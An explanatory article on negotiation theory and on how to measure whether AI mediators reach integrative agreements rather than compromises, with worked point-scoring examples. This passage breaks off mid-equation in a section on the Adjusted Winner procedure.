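# Can AI mediators find integrative solutions instead of compromises?

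## Integrative agreements, compromises and mediators

Negotiation is a discussion in which two or more parties who want different things try to reach an agreement. In mediation, a neutral third party helps them but cannot impose a settlement, as an arbitrator or judge can. Researchers have begun to use large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, as mediators. A mediator can bring two parties to a compromise by persuading each to move towards the middle. Sometimes a better agreement is possible, because the parties value things differently and can trade them, or because there is an option neither has thought of. Negotiation scholars call this better kind of agreement integrative. An AI mediator that settles many disputes may still find few integrative agreements.

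Mary Parker Follett, an American writer on politics and management, distinguished integration from compromise a century ago in a lecture on business administration. *Constructive Conflict* (Follett, 1925) names three ways of dealing with a conflict. In domination, one side wins. In compromise, each side gives up a little for the sake of peace. In integration, the parties find a solution in which both desires have a place and neither side sacrifices anything. In her example, another reader in a small room of a Harvard library wanted the window open and Follett wanted it shut. They opened the window in the next room, where nobody was sitting. This suited both of them because the other reader only wanted more air and Follett only wanted to keep the north wind from blowing on her. Leaving the first window half open would have been a compromise, with some draught for Follett and less air for the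 other reader.

Follett had two objections to compromise. The first was that it does not last, because people who have given up part of what they wanted will come back for the rest. She offered little evidence for this beyond inviting her audience to watch industrial and international disputes. Her second objection, that people who expect to be met halfway have a reason to exaggerate their demands, is better supported. In a Massachusetts wage dispute, the lowest-paid women in an industry were earning eight or nine dollars a week, and two of their representatives demanded a minimum of $22.40. Nobody could have expected to get that in one step, so the employers learned nothing about what the women really thought they should have. A mediator who splits the difference between stated demands gives both sides the same reason to exaggerate.

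Forty years later, in *A Behavioral Theory of Labor Negotiations* (1965), the industrial relations scholars Richard Walton and Robert McKersie supplied the terms the field still uses. Distributive bargaining divides a fixed amount, so one side's gain is the other's loss. Integrative bargaining is joint problem-solving that leaves both sides better off. *Robert McKersie*, an obituary from the Program on Negotiation, illustrates the difference with a union and an employer. They bargain distributively when they argue over the size of a raise, and integratively when the union accepts a smaller raise in return for better health benefits. The swap helps both only if the benefits are worth more to the workers than they cost the employer. Mayor writes in *Remembering Robert McKersie, who reshaped how we understand negotiation* that the parties can also reframe or enlarge the issue itself.

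Most negotiations involve both integration and compromise. De Dreu (2014), a psychologist's review of negotiation research, gives the example of a landowner in an expensive part of town who meets the owner of a hotel chain. Both would profit from a sale, but the landowner wants a high price and the hotel owner a low one. If the landowner cares most about avoiding long-term risk and the hotel owner about closing quickly, a contract that protects the landowner from that risk and provides a fast handover will suit both better than meeting halfway on every clause. They will still have to haggle over the price.

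The meaning of "integration" has narrowed since Follett's day. According to the LPE Project's *A labor theory of negotiation from integration to value creation*, early theorists of workplace conflict used the word to mean that labour and management could reorient their interests by creating new common values together, whereas scholars now use it to mean the creation of economic value. The narrower sense covers only how far an agreement satisfies the wants the parties already have. This is easier to measure, but it leaves out any change a mediator makes in what people want.

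This rests on a distinction between positions and interests. A position is what a party demands, and an interest is the reason for the demand. For example, someone may demand that a window stay shut because they don't want to sit in a draught. Roger Fisher and William Ury popularised the two terms in their handbook *Getting to Yes* (1981), which borrows the library story and thanks Follett for it in the acknowledgements, as quoted in Wolters Kluwer's *To Mary Parker Follett*. Two positions can be incompatible even when the interests behind them are not, because there is usually more than one way to satisfy an interest.

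### Five routes to an integrative agreement

In *Achieving Integrative Agreements*, the social psychologist Dean Pruitt (1983) lists five ways to reach an integrative agreement, and one dispute can illustrate them all. Two bakers rent a kitchen with one large oven, and each wants it from five to seven in the morning. The obvious compromise is an hour each.

Expanding the pie means adding to whatever is scarce, as when the landlord puts in a second oven. In logrolling, each side gives way on the issue it cares about less in return for the issue it cares about more. If the bakers are also quarrelling over a storeroom, one might take the oven and the other the storeroom. Nonspecific compensation gives one party what it wants and compensates the other with something unrelated. For example, one baker gets the oven and does the other's accounts for a year. Cost cutting also gives one party what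 it wants, but it removes the loss the other would have suffered. If the second baker objects to a later start only because her delivery driver leaves at seven, the first can deliver her loaves on his own round.

Follett's window is an example of bridging, in which neither party gets its original demand and someone devises a new option that meets the most important interests behind both. The bakers want the oven at dawn because their customers want warm bread when the shops open. They could take turns using the oven the previous afternoon to bake their loaves most of the way, then finish them in a few minutes in the small ovens at their own shops.

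These routes require different knowledge. A mediator can propose trading the oven for the storeroom knowing only which issue matters more to whom. Cost cutting and bridging usually require some knowledge of the interests behind the proposals. Pruitt suggests arranging those interests in a tree, with the more basic ones supporting the more superficial. The demand for the oven at five comes from the wish to sell warm bread at seven, which comes from the wish to keep the morning customers. The mediator has more solutions to choose from at each step down the tree.

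The most important distinction for judging an AI mediator is between trading within a fixed list of issues and inventing an option that nobody had listed. Logrolling is purely trading. Every term of the eventual deal is already listed, so a mediator that knows the parties' priorities can search for the best combination. Bridging requires invention, and expanding the pie and cost cutting often do too, since somebody has to think of the second oven or the empty space in the van. An experimenter who has assigned points to every issue in advance can score a trade exactly, but an option that no one foresaw has no points until somebody values it. Finding every trade in a scored exercise therefore doesn't show that a model can invent an option like the half-baked loaves.

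### What a trade is worth

A numerical example shows where the gain from logrolling comes from. Suppose the bakers, A and B, each divide 100 points between the two issues according to how much each issue matters to them. A gives 80 points to the oven and 20 to the storeroom, while B gives 20 to the oven and 80 to the storeroom. Assume that half of the oven time is worth half of the oven's points, and likewise for the storeroom.

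If A and B each get half of the oven and half of the storeroom, A gets 40 points from the oven and 10 from the storeroom, and B gets 10 and 40, so each has 50. If A takes the whole oven and B the whole storeroom, each has 80. Their joint points, the sum of what the agreement is worth to each by their own weights, rise from 100 to 160 without either having to be generous.

If both bakers weight the oven at 80 and the storeroom at 20, their joint total is 100 however they divide the two, so one baker can gain points only if the other loses them.

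| Settlement | A weights 80/20, B weights 20/80 | Both weight 80/20 |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the oven time and the storeroom | A 50, B 50 | A 50, B 50 |
| A takes the oven, B the storeroom | A 80, B 80 | A 80, B 20 |
| B takes the oven, A the storeroom | A 20, B 20 | A 20, B 80 |

The integrative potential of a dispute, meaning how much the parties could gain by trading, depends on how much their priorities differ, not on how reasonable they are. If their priorities are identical, no mediator can find a trade that helps both, and any improvement has to come from an option outside the list.

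Real priorities often differ by less than this. Suppose A still weights the issues 80/20 but B weights them 60/40, so both care more about the oven. They can still trade. If B takes the whole storeroom and a quarter of the oven time, and A takes the rest of the oven time, A has 60 points and B has 55, where halving everything would have given them 50 each. If A's share of the oven time drops to 65 per cent, A has 52 points and B has 61. Both bakers do better under either division than under the even split, but A prefers the first and B the second, so they still have to bargain distributively over the oven within an integrative deal. Lipsky, Seeber and Avgar (2015), in *From the Negotiating Arena to Conflict Management*, recall that Walton and McKersie themselves saw the two kinds of bargaining as ends of a spectrum, and complain that later writers treated them as alternatives.

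It also matters whether the parties negotiate issues together or one at a time. If the bakers settle the oven before they discuss the storeroom, they will probably split each in half, because they have nothing to trade when only one issue is open. De Dreu therefore recommends package offers, which cover many issues at once.

### Why people miss such trades

The calculation is easy when both sides' weights are known, but negotiators usually know only their own. Thompson and Hastie (1990), in *Social perception in negotiation*, found in two studies that most people enter a negotiation expecting the other party's interests to be completely opposed to their own. Negotiators who came to understand the other side's interests accurately did better, and those who did so early earned more than those who did so late. Most of this learning took place within the first few minutes. Bazerman (2003), in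 *The Mythical Fixed Pie*, counts among the most destructive assumptions in negotiation the belief that the total value is fixed, so that any gain for one side is a loss for the other.

Negotiators also sometimes fail to notice that both sides want the same outcome on an issue. Bazerman describes a simulated negotiation in which Leigh Thompson included two such issues among eight, and 39 per cent of the pairs failed to agree on the outcome they both preferred for at least one of the two. Thompson and Hastie found this error unrelated to the fixed-pie belief, so a mediator who corrects one may leave the other in place.

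De Dreu traces the fixed-pie belief to a general habit of assuming that other people see the world as we do. A baker who cares most about the oven assumes that the other baker does too. He also points to the appeal of simple fairness rules. An equal division is easy to propose and hard to object to, but in a negotiation over several issues it leads people away from the better deal. In the first version of the example, splitting the oven time and the storeroom in half looks fair but leaves each baker 30 points worse off.

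People also judge a proposal less favourably when they distrust its source. In a 1990 experiment that Bazerman recounts, Lee Ross and Connie Stillinger asked people to judge an arms-reduction proposal. Of those who believed that it came from the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, 56 per cent thought that it dramatically favoured the Soviet Union, and 28 per cent thought that it served both sides equally. When the interviewer implied that President Reagan had made the proposal, only 27 per cent thought that it dramatically favoured the Soviet Union, and 45 per cent thought that it served both sides equally. This is a good argument for having a mediator at all, since a mediator can propose terms that would look like a trick if they came from the opponent.

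Thompson and Hastie, in *Judgment tasks and biases in negotiation*, report that many negotiators become less biased as they talk and discover chances for joint gain. Montgomery (2020), in *Multiparty Negotiations and the Fixed Pie Perception*, describes research in which negotiators in groups of more than two found effective agreements as often as pairs did. The researchers attributed this to the larger setting breaking the fixed-pie assumption.

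However, goodwill alone does not produce integrative agreements. A meta-analysis that De Dreu cites found that negotiators reach more of them when they combine strong concern for their own results with strong concern for the other side's. Pruitt likewise recommends that negotiators keep their aspirations while cooperating to find ways to meet them. Negotiators who give way at once to be agreeable skip this search. A mediator who only makes both parties more conciliatory may therefore bring them to a compromise sooner but to an integrative agreement less often.

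### What a mediator does, and what an AI mediator is

Mediators usually describe their work as facilitative or evaluative. A facilitative mediator runs the conversation, asks each side what it needs and why, and leaves the parties to work out the terms. An evaluative mediator gives opinions on how strong each side's case is, what a court would probably award, and what a sensible settlement would look like. Many mediators mix the two. Facilitative questions bring out the parties' interests, so they seem better suited to bridging, while a forecast of a court award tends to focus the talk on a single sum of money. But an evaluative mediator who knows both sides' priorities can also propose a trade.

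Much of that knowledge comes from the private caucus, in which the mediator talks to one party alone and keeps what it says in confidence. A baker who would never admit to a rival that the storeroom matters more than the oven may admit it to a mediator. After two such meetings the mediator is the only person in the building who can see both columns of weights. (Parties may mislead a mediator too, and bargaining theory has a good deal to say about when they will.)

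According to the abstract of Pruitt's chapter, integrative agreements usually require a third party working with the two sides. That is too strong as a general rule, because many of Thompson and Hastie's negotiators found joint gains on their own. Third parties can also be useful after the parties have settled. Bazerman describes a proposal by Howard Raiffa, a founder of negotiation analysis, for a "post-settlement settlement", in which two parties who already have a deal hire an outsider to look for one they would both prefer. Either party can veto the new terms and keep the old ones. The parties risk little, and the procedure is a clean test of whether a mediator can find integrative solutions, because one who can only split differences will have nothing to offer.

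An AI mediator is a language model in this neutral role that may suggest terms but cannot impose them. AI systems also take part in negotiations in other roles, and it is easy to confuse evidence about one role with evidence about another. MIT Sloan's *4 seats AI can occupy at the negotiating table*, from September 2026, presents a scheme by Jared Curhan of MIT and Jonathan Gratch of Vanderbilt University that distinguishes the roles by the system's position: in front of a person as an agent that does the bargaining, beside a person as a coach, behind a team as support, or between the parties as a mediator.

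The agent in this scheme is an AI negotiator. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) studied transcripts from a large competition in which such agents bargained autonomously. Conversations in which agents expressed gratitude and asked questions were more likely to end in a deal, while long conversations were more likely to end without one. A coach is an AI adviser to one side. The Program on Negotiation describes a coach called ACE, which spots a user's mistakes and gives feedback on them. In an experiment with two negotiations in a row, this feedback improved people's performance significantly compared with no feedback or another type of feedback.

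We can't learn much about mediation from either result. An adviser can succeed completely by getting its user a larger share of the same total value, and a negotiator represents whoever deployed it. A mediator hears both sides and gets no share itself, so a fair test has to measure the agreement's combined value to the two parties.

### When a compromise is the best agreement available

Lipsky and colleagues object to the habit of treating "integrative" as a word for "good" and "compromise" as a word for "feeble". They note that Walton and McKersie made no such judgement, and held that the tactics at either end of their spectrum suit some circumstances and not others.

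If price is the only issue, as in Bazerman's example of two people haggling over a piece of jewellery in a bazaar, the parties have nothing to trade. Every price that both would accept is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other available agreement is better for one party without being worse for the other. The midpoint is as efficient as any other acceptable price, and many people would call it the fairest. The same holds for the bakers with identical weights, unless one of them thinks of something new. Searching for a better deal also takes time that the stakes may not justify. Bazerman remarks that friends who settle for their second or third choice of restaurant come to no lasting harm. A compromise is also a success when the realistic alternative is an impasse that would leave both parties worse off.

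The agreement with the most joint points is also not always the one to recommend. In the version of the example where A gives the oven 80 points and the storeroom 20, and B gives them 60 and 40, the joint total is highest when A gets the whole oven and B the whole storeroom. A then has 80 points and B has 40, for a total of 120, compared with 100 if they halve everything. But B would get 50 points from the halves, so B does better to insist on the compromise unless A offers something more.

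## How to measure whether an agreement is integrative

The 120-point swap is the best agreement for the bakers in the last example if we count joint points, but the division that gives A 60 points and B 55 is better by another common measure. Whether an AI mediator is found to "create value" therefore depends on the measure used. The measures below cover what an agreement is worth to the parties, how they reached it, or how they feel about it. Consensus scores and endorsement ratings instead measure how much people agree, regardless of what the agreement is worth to them.

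The measures are easy to compare in a dispute over a basketball jersey, which *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) used to test AI mediators against human ones. A buyer ordered the jersey online for a sick nephew, believes the wrong one arrived and wants a refund. The seller says the buyer misread the listing. Each has posted a bad review of the other. They can agree on no refund, a partial refund or a full one. Each review can stay up or come down, and either side can apologise.

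### Joint points

Before the talks each party divides 100 points among the issues. An agreement is then worth this much to a party:

points = (weight of issue 1 × level on issue 1) + (weight of issue 2 × level on issue 2) + …

The level runs from 0 (the party's worst outcome on the issue) to 1 (its best). A partial refund counts as 0.5 for both sides. Joint points are the buyer's points plus the seller's.

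Hale and Gratch report average weights for each role. The buyer gives 57 points to the refund, 16 to having the seller's review withdrawn, 14 to keeping the buyer's own review up and 13 to receiving an apology. The seller gives 38.9 to paying no refund, 30.3 to having the buyer's review withdrawn, 15.7 to keeping the seller's own review up and 15.1 to an apology. If we leave out the apologies, three refund levels and two reviews, each kept up or withdrawn, make twelve possible packages. A half refund with both reviews withdrawn gives the buyer 28.5 + 16 = 44.5 points and the seller 19.45 + 30.3 = 49.75. The table compares this package with three others, and its last column gives the product of the two parties' points, for reasons explained below.

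| Package | Buyer | Seller | Joint points | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half refund, both reviews kept | 42.5 | 35.15 | 77.65 | 1,494 |
| Half refund, both reviews withdrawn | 44.5 | 49.75 | 94.25 | 2,214 |
| Full refund, only the buyer's review withdrawn | 57 | 46 | 103 | 2,622 |
| Full refund, both reviews withdrawn | 73 | 30.3 | 103.3 | 2,212 |

A full refund with both reviews withdrawn has the most joint points of all twelve packages. It beats a full refund with only the buyer's review withdrawn by 0.3 points, because withdrawing the seller's review gains the buyer 16 points and loses the seller 15.7. Whether this is an improvement depends on whether a buyer's point is worth as much as a seller's. The only reason to think so is that both had 100 points to give out, but people get 100 whether they hardly care about the dispute or their business depends on it. If each of the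 seller's points counted double, the package with the most joint points would be no refund with only the buyer's review withdrawn, which gives the seller everything.

The weights are also uncertain. Hale and Gratch asked people for their preferences again after the dispute, and the average rank correlation between the two sets of answers was 0.58, where 1 means the order did not change. Some people may have filled in the form carelessly the first time. Others may have changed their minds during the argument, which a mediator might hope for. Either way, a lead of 0.3 points is too small to show which package is better. If the seller's own review were worth half a point more to the seller, the order of the two full-refund packages would reverse. The gap of about 25 points between those packages and a half refund with both reviews kept is harder to attribute to uncertain weights.

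Adding up points for each issue separately can also give the wrong total. Robu and Klein (2025), in *Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes*, say such additive formulas are often too simple for real negotiations because the value of one term can depend on another, so they add terms for combinations of issues. For example, the buyer may want to keep the bad review up only as long as the seller has the money. A full refund then removes the 14 points for keeping it up, so a full refund with only the seller's review withdrawn is worth 73 points to the buyer instead of 87. If both reviews are withdrawn, the buyer still gets 73 points, and the seller gets 30.3 instead of none. Under the additive formula, this improvement would look like a 14-point loss for the buyer.

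Hale and Gratch score a walk-away as zero for both sides, so average joint points depend on both how often the parties settle and how good the settlements are. A mediator can therefore have a higher average than another without ever finding a trade. For example, a mediator who settles 70 per cent of disputes at 80 joint points each averages 56, while one who settles half at 100 points each averages 50.

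This happened in the competition between AI negotiators that *Advancing AI Negotiations* describes. In negotiations with room for trades, agents whose instructions emphasised warmth created more value, mainly because they avoided impasses. Among the negotiations that ended in a deal, warmth had no significant effect on the value created. Tripp and Sondak (1992), in *An evaluation of dependent variables in experimental negotiation studies*, treat impasse rates and Pareto efficiency as separate outcomes, and studies of mediators need to do the same. Even then, the comparison is imperfect, because a mediator who settles more disputes probably settles some of the harder ones, which may lower the average quality of the agreements.

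### Pareto efficiency and the Nash product

We can test for Pareto efficiency without adding one person's points to another's. A half refund with both reviews kept is not efficient, because both parties could do better. If both withdrew their reviews, the buyer would give up 14 points and gain 16, and the seller would give up 15.7 and gain 30.3. The package with both reviews withdrawn therefore dominates the one with both kept. A mediator who only split the money would miss this trade.

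Splitting the money can still be Pareto efficient. A half refund with both reviews withdrawn gives the buyer 44.5 points and the seller 49.75, and every other listed package gives at least one of them less. Seven of the twelve packages are efficient and make up the efficient frontier. They include one that gives the seller 84.9 points and the buyer none, and one that gives the buyer 87 and the seller none. A mediator could therefore always side with the seller and still reach only Pareto efficient agreements.

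The result also depends on which options the experimenter listed. *Reducing Cognitive Effort in Scoring Negotiation Space Using the Fuzzy Clustering Model* distinguishes efficiency among the listed packages from extreme efficiency, a stricter test that also compares each package with mixtures of the others. If the parties could agree on any percentage refund, an 80 per cent refund with only the buyer's review withdrawn would give the buyer 45.6 points and the seller 53.8. Both would prefer this to a 50 per cent refund with both reviews withdrawn, which is efficient only because the experimenter listed just three refund amounts.

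A yes-or-no test treats a near miss and a disaster alike, so researchers may also measure how far an agreement falls short. One way is to plot the buyer's points against the seller's and take the straight-line distance to the nearest efficient package:

distance = the smallest value, over all efficient packages, of √[(difference in buyer's points)² + (difference in seller's points)²]

For a half refund with both reviews kept, the nearest efficient package is a half refund with both withdrawn. The buyer's points differ by 2 between the two packages and the seller's by 14.6, so the distance is about 14.7. Every package on the frontier, including the two extremes, has a distance of zero. This measure also requires us to compare one person's points with another's again, because stretching either scale changes the distance.

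The Nash product, named after the mathematician John Nash, takes some account of how the parties share the gains:

Nash product = (buyer's points − buyer's points without agreement) × (seller's points − seller's points without agreement)

If walking away is worth zero to both parties, a full refund with only the buyer's review withdrawn has the highest product of the two parties' points among the twelve packages, 57 × 46 = 2,622. A full refund with both reviews withdrawn, which comes first on joint points, has a product of 2,212, slightly less than a half refund with both withdrawn. Multiplying penalises lopsided agreements, because a loss of 16 points lowers the product by a larger share when a party has few points to start with. It also removes one weakness of joint points, since doubling all of the seller's points doubles every product and leaves the order unchanged.

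The Nash product depends heavily on what each side has without an agreement. Hale and Gratch set this to zero, which fits their experiment because nobody earned a bonus after walking away. If walking away instead left things as they were, with no refund and both reviews up, it would be worth 14 points to the buyer and 54.6 to the seller by the same weights. The seller would then do better by walking away than by accepting any of the four packages in the table. The package with the highest Nash product would be a half refund with only the buyer's review withdrawn, which is worth 28.5 points to the buyer and 65.45 to the seller. A mediator in a real dispute would need to find out what each party expects to happen if the talks fail.

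Clyman (1995), in *Measures of Joint Performance in Dyadic Mixed-Motive Negotiations*, argues that every measure of joint performance has this kind of problem, because in some negotiations using it amounts to endorsing a particular division of the resources. For example, ranking the two full-refund packages by joint points implies that the buyer's extra 16 points justify the seller's loss of 15.7, while ranking them by the Nash product implies the opposite. The practical remedy is to publish each party's points as well as any combined figure, so that readers can see who gained.

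### How much there was to gain

A fair test of a mediator also needs a measure of the opportunity. Researchers have tried to supply one for decades, and *Integrative Potential and Information Exchange as Antecedents of Joint Benefit* (1990) introduced an early version. Hale and Gratch use a formula based on the cosine similarity of the two lists of weights, which measures how nearly the lists point in the same direction:

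integrative potential = 1 − (b · s) / (|b| × |s|)

Here b is the buyer's list of weights and s is the seller's. The dot product b · s is the sum, across all issues, of the buyer's weight times the seller's weight. The length of a list, |b| or |s|, is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. The potential is 0 when the parties divide their points in the same proportions and 1 when no issue matters to both.

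For the average buyer and seller, with apologies included, b · s is 57 × 38.9 + 14 × 30.3 + 16 × 15.7 + 13 × 15.1, or 3,089. The length of b is 62.2 and the length of s is 53.9. Dividing 3,089 by the product of the lengths gives a similarity of about 0.92, so the potential is about 0.08.

The potential is so low because both parties care most about the refund, which contributes 2,217 of the 3,089. The main difference between the lists is that the seller cares more about the buyer's review, but this difference is too small to offset the shared priority. The averages also don't show how much sellers varied. Their weights on the refund had a mean of 38.9 and a standard deviation of 20.4, so many sellers were far from average. A seller who gave 10 points to the refund, 60 to getting the buyer's review withdrawn and 15 to each of the other issues would have a potential of 0.54 with the same buyer.

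A trade can bring a meaningful gain even when the potential is near zero. The bakers with weights of 80/20 and 60/40 have a potential of only 0.06, yet one possible trade raises their joint points from 100 to 115 and leaves both better off. The formula is useful for comparing how much room disputes leave for trading, but it doesn't show how many points the parties could gain.

The formula also assumes that the parties want opposite things on every issue, so it counts apologies as a priority they compete over. But each side's weight is for receiving an apology, and both can receive one. Under the stated weights, exchanging apologies would add 13 points for the buyer and 15.1 for the seller. The weights subtract nothing for giving an apology, although many people would find it hard to do.

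To measure how much of the opportunity the parties took, Majer, Schweinsberg and colleagues (2022), in *Conflict Strength*, compare the outcome with a plain compromise:

share realised = (outcome − compromise) / (best joint outcome − compromise)

Tripp and Sondak define a compromise as the "agreement of the middle level on each issue". In a classic exercise by Dean Pruitt and Steven Lewis, a buyer and a seller set prices for iron, coal and sulfur. The buyer can earn up to $2,000 on iron and $800 on coal, while the seller can earn up to $800 on iron and $2,000 on coal. Sulfur is worth up to $1,200 to each, so whatever one side gains on it, the other loses. Middle prices on all three give each side $2,000. If the buyer gets the best iron price, the seller gets the best coal price and they split the sulfur, each earns $2,600. A pair who earn $2,300 each have therefore achieved half of the possible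 gain over the compromise.

A review in the jersey dispute is either kept or withdrawn, so there is no middle level. Majer and colleagues suggest calculating a midpoint in such cases, which here means giving each side half of its points on the issue. With apologies left out, the compromise is worth 43.5 points to the buyer and 42.45 to the seller. When the formula is applied to joint points, a half refund with both reviews withdrawn has a share of 48 per cent. A half refund with both reviews kept scores minus 48 per cent because it is worse than the calculated compromise for both sides. A full refund with only the buyer's review withdrawn scores 98 per cent and is better than the compromise for both sides.

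A full refund with both reviews withdrawn scores 100 per cent on the share realised, yet it leaves the seller 12 points below the compromise. By Follett's standard, it is closer to a win for the buyer than to an integrative agreement. The problem hardly arises in the iron and coal exercise, where the best joint outcome gives both sides the same profit. Majer and colleagues limited their review to exercises with symmetric payoffs. Real disputes are rarely symmetric, so a study of mediators should also count how often both parties do better than the compromise.

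Shares from different exercises are not directly comparable either. Majer and colleagues calculated a conflict strength for 68 negotiation exercises:

conflict strength = 1 − (best joint outcome − compromise) / (best individual outcome − compromise)

All three outcomes are measured in one party's points. In the iron and coal exercise, the best result for one side is $4,000, so the conflict strength is 1 − 600/2,000 = 0.70. This is also the average for the whole set, which ranged from 0.42 to 1.00. Negotiators tended to realise a smaller share of the potential when conflict strength was higher (a correlation of −0.42). An AI mediator whose parties realise 80 per cent of the potential in an easy exercise may therefore be no better than one whose parties realise 50 per cent in a hard one.

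### Counting trade-offs in transcripts

Researchers can also study the mediator's own messages. Hale and Gratch had a language model label every message that suggested a trade-off, then calculated a rate:

trade-off rate = messages suggesting a trade-off / opportunities to intervene

The mediator could intervene after each message from the buyer or the seller. This measure helps explain outcomes, because a mediator that never suggests a trade is unlikely to be responsible for one.

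Hale and Gratch's category of trade-off suggestions blurs the distinction between integration and compromise, however. It includes an AI mediator's proposal for a specific exchange, in which the buyer apologises briefly and the seller removes a review the same day and gives a 20 per cent store credit. It also includes a human mediator's remark that both sides "will have to make some compromises", which is a general call for concessions of the kind that leads to splitting the difference. A stricter label would require the message to name something each side gives and something it gets, and to match the parties' stated priorities.

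The count also doesn't measure whether the suggestions were good. A mediator who proposes the same unwanted swap six times gets a higher rate than one who proposes a single trade that both sides accept. Weingart, Thompson and colleagues (1990), in *Tactical behavior and negotiation outcomes*, found that about 40 per cent of human negotiators' offers were systematic concessions, but that the proportion of such offers was unrelated to the efficiency of the final agreement. Sharing information did appear to help. Researchers should therefore check that a frequent tactic goes with better agreements before treating it as a sign of skill.

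### Asking the parties how they feel

The Subjective Value Inventory, which Curhan and two colleagues introduced in 2006, is a questionnaire for people who have just negotiated. Its sixteen questions cover four subjects: the outcome, the person's own performance, the fairness of the process and the relationship with the other side. People answer on a scale from 1 to 7, and the score is an average:

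subjective value = sum of the answers / number of questions answered

Researchers can also compute a separate average for the four questions on each subject. The questionnaire can measure things that points don't. For example, a seller who gets a good price after an hour of insults may never want to deal with the buyer again.

Satisfaction can't show that an agreement is integrative, because people don't know what they missed. A buyer and a seller who settle on a half refund and keep both reviews up may be satisfied. Neither knows how much each issue matters to the other, so neither realizes that both would gain if the reviews came down. People who believe that one side can gain only at the other's expense may be especially satisfied with an even split.

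People can also rate negotiators differently when their agreements are equally good. In *People prefer to negotiate with women, even when outcomes are identical*, students rated their partners on qualities such as trust, fairness and whether they tried to create value and "expand the pie", and the researchers calculated the economic results separately. People preferred to negotiate with women even though the outcomes did not differ. An AI mediator that writes politely might likewise get high ratings for an ordinary compromise. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, the counterparts of warm agents had higher subjective value, but warmth did not significantly increase the value of completed deals.

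Those counterparts were also AI agents, and they filled in the questionnaire themselves. Such ratings had a correlation of 0.54 with those of people who negotiated with the agents, so the two sets of ratings share less than a third of their variation (0.54² ≈ 0.29). That may be enough to compare large groups of agents, but a model's answers are a poor substitute for asking the people in a particular dispute.

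### Options that nobody listed

Only the listed options have point values, so measures based on points give no credit for a new option reached by bridging. Hale and Gratch's AI mediators suggested bridging options that the scoring scheme doesn't include, such as store credit, updating the reviews to say that the parties had resolved the problem, and returning the jersey for a full refund with the buyer paying for shipping.

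The scoring formula can miss a lot of value by leaving out the return of the jersey. Suppose the buyer has no use for the jersey and the seller can resell it, recovering half the cost of the refund. If the buyer returns it for a full refund and both reviews are withdrawn, the agreement is worth 73 points to the buyer and 49.75 to the seller. The joint total of 122.75 is far above anything on the list. The formula would count only the refund and the withdrawn reviews, giving the buyer the same 73 points but the seller only 30.3. It can also overstate an agreement's value, because it leaves out what the buyer pays for shipping.

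Even research on creativity in negotiation can use a scoring system that gives no credit for solutions the negotiators invent. *The Impact of Mixed Emotions on Creativity in Negotiation* used an exercise in which the owners of an ice-cream shop and a bakery plan a shared store. They negotiate six issues with two to five options each, and the researchers judged each pair by joint gains, with 16,100 points as the "non-creative" threshold. The hidden way to increase joint gains is logrolling, in which the owners trade concessions on staffing for concessions on design. A pair who thought of a better way to share the store outside these options would earn no points for it.

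Wilson and Thompson's (2014) review, *Creativity and negotiation research*, found only four studies of whether creative people negotiate better. It found even fewer that tried to make negotiators think creatively and measured the result, although negotiation experts routinely advise people to brainstorm.

One solution is to design a dispute that nobody can settle from the list. *Why It Pays to Get Inside the Head of Your Opponent* (Galinsky, Maddux and colleagues, 2008) used the sale of a petrol station in which the buyer's maximum price was below the seller's minimum. But the seller would need work after a long sailing trip, and the buyer needed managers, so they could agree on a lower price if the buyer promised the seller a job. The settlement rate in such an exercise measures how often people find the hidden agreement. This measure works less well for a language model whose training data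 describes the exercise, and it detects only solutions that the designer foresaw.

Researchers can ask the parties to value unforeseen options afterwards. A rating out of ten would be hard to combine with the original weights, so it is better to ask what size of cash refund would be just as good as the new term. If the buyer says that the store credit is as good as a 10 per cent refund, it is worth 5.7 points to the buyer. If the seller says that it costs no more than a 5 per cent refund, the seller loses about 1.9 points. The credit then adds nearly 4 joint points. These answers come from the people who have to live with the agreement, but after signing, they may want to justify what they have signed. Asking each party privately before the final acceptance would reduce this problem.

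Expert coding avoids it by using people with no stake in the result. Two coders could independently read each agreement, mark every term that was not on the list and judge which interest it serves. Outsiders' ratings can pick up differences between groups, as they did in an experiment by Curhan, Tatiana Labuzova and Aditi Mehta on ideas for a building project near MIT, which Walsh describes in *Should we allow criticism while brainstorming?* When the instructions encouraged criticism, outside observers rated the ideas of cooperative groups as 17 per cent more creative and those of competitive groups as 23 per cent less creative. But coders are better at establishing that a term is new than at judging its worth to the parties, who may find a creative term worthless and a dull one, such as sending the jersey back, enough to settle the whole dispute.

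A blind comparison tests the invented option's worth more directly. The researcher shows each party the agreement with the invented option and the best listed package, without saying which came from the mediator, and each party privately picks one. If both pick the agreement with the invented option, it is better for both, and the researcher doesn't have to add their points together. The jersey's return would pass this test against the listed package with the highest Nash product, since the buyer would have 73 points instead of 57 and the seller 49.75 instead of 46. Against the listed package with the most joint points, the seller would gain but the buyer would be indifferent. Researchers should therefore choose the comparison package in advance, or use several from the frontier.

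Keeping the comparison blind is difficult, because people recognise an agreement they have just spent half an hour negotiating. The researcher could run the comparison before the mediator puts the option to the parties, or give the two agreements to new people who have read the same instructions and weights. Someone should also rewrite both agreements in the same plain style, because a language model's fluent prose could otherwise win votes for an agreement that is no better than the other.

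## What bargaining theory says a mediator can achieve

An AI mediator may fall short of the best agreement because it overlooked a trade, or because no mediator could have brought the parties to that agreement. Bargaining theory helps separate the two cases by describing the limits on what any mediator can achieve. The limit is high when the mediator knows what the parties want, and lower when they have reasons to hide it. When a dispute has many linked issues, even a fully informed mediator may be unable to search every possible package.

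### When the mediator knows both sides' priorities

If both parties honestly divide 100 points among the issues, a mediator can find a good trade with pencil and paper. Steven Brams and Alan Taylor devised a procedure for this, called Adjusted Winner, in the 1990s. *Some Results on Adjusted Winner* (Salame, Pacuit and Parikh, 2005) illustrates it with Ann and Bob, who have three goods to divide.

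| Good | Ann's points | Bob's points | Ann's points ÷ Bob's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 7 | 1.43 |
| 2 | 65 | 43 | 1.51 |
| 3 | 25 | 50 | 0.50 |

The mediator starts by giving each good to whoever values it more. Ann gets goods 1 and 2, worth 75 points to her, and Bob gets good 3, worth 50 to him. Since Ann is ahead, the mediator moves goods from her to Bob until their points are equal, beginning with the good that has the lowest ratio in the last column. Each point that Bob gains from good 1 costs Ann 1.43 points, while a point from good 2 would cost her 1.51. Once Bob has all of good 1, Ann has 65 points and Bob has 57. The mediator then finds the share p of good 2 that Ann should keep:

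65p = 57 + 43(1 − p)

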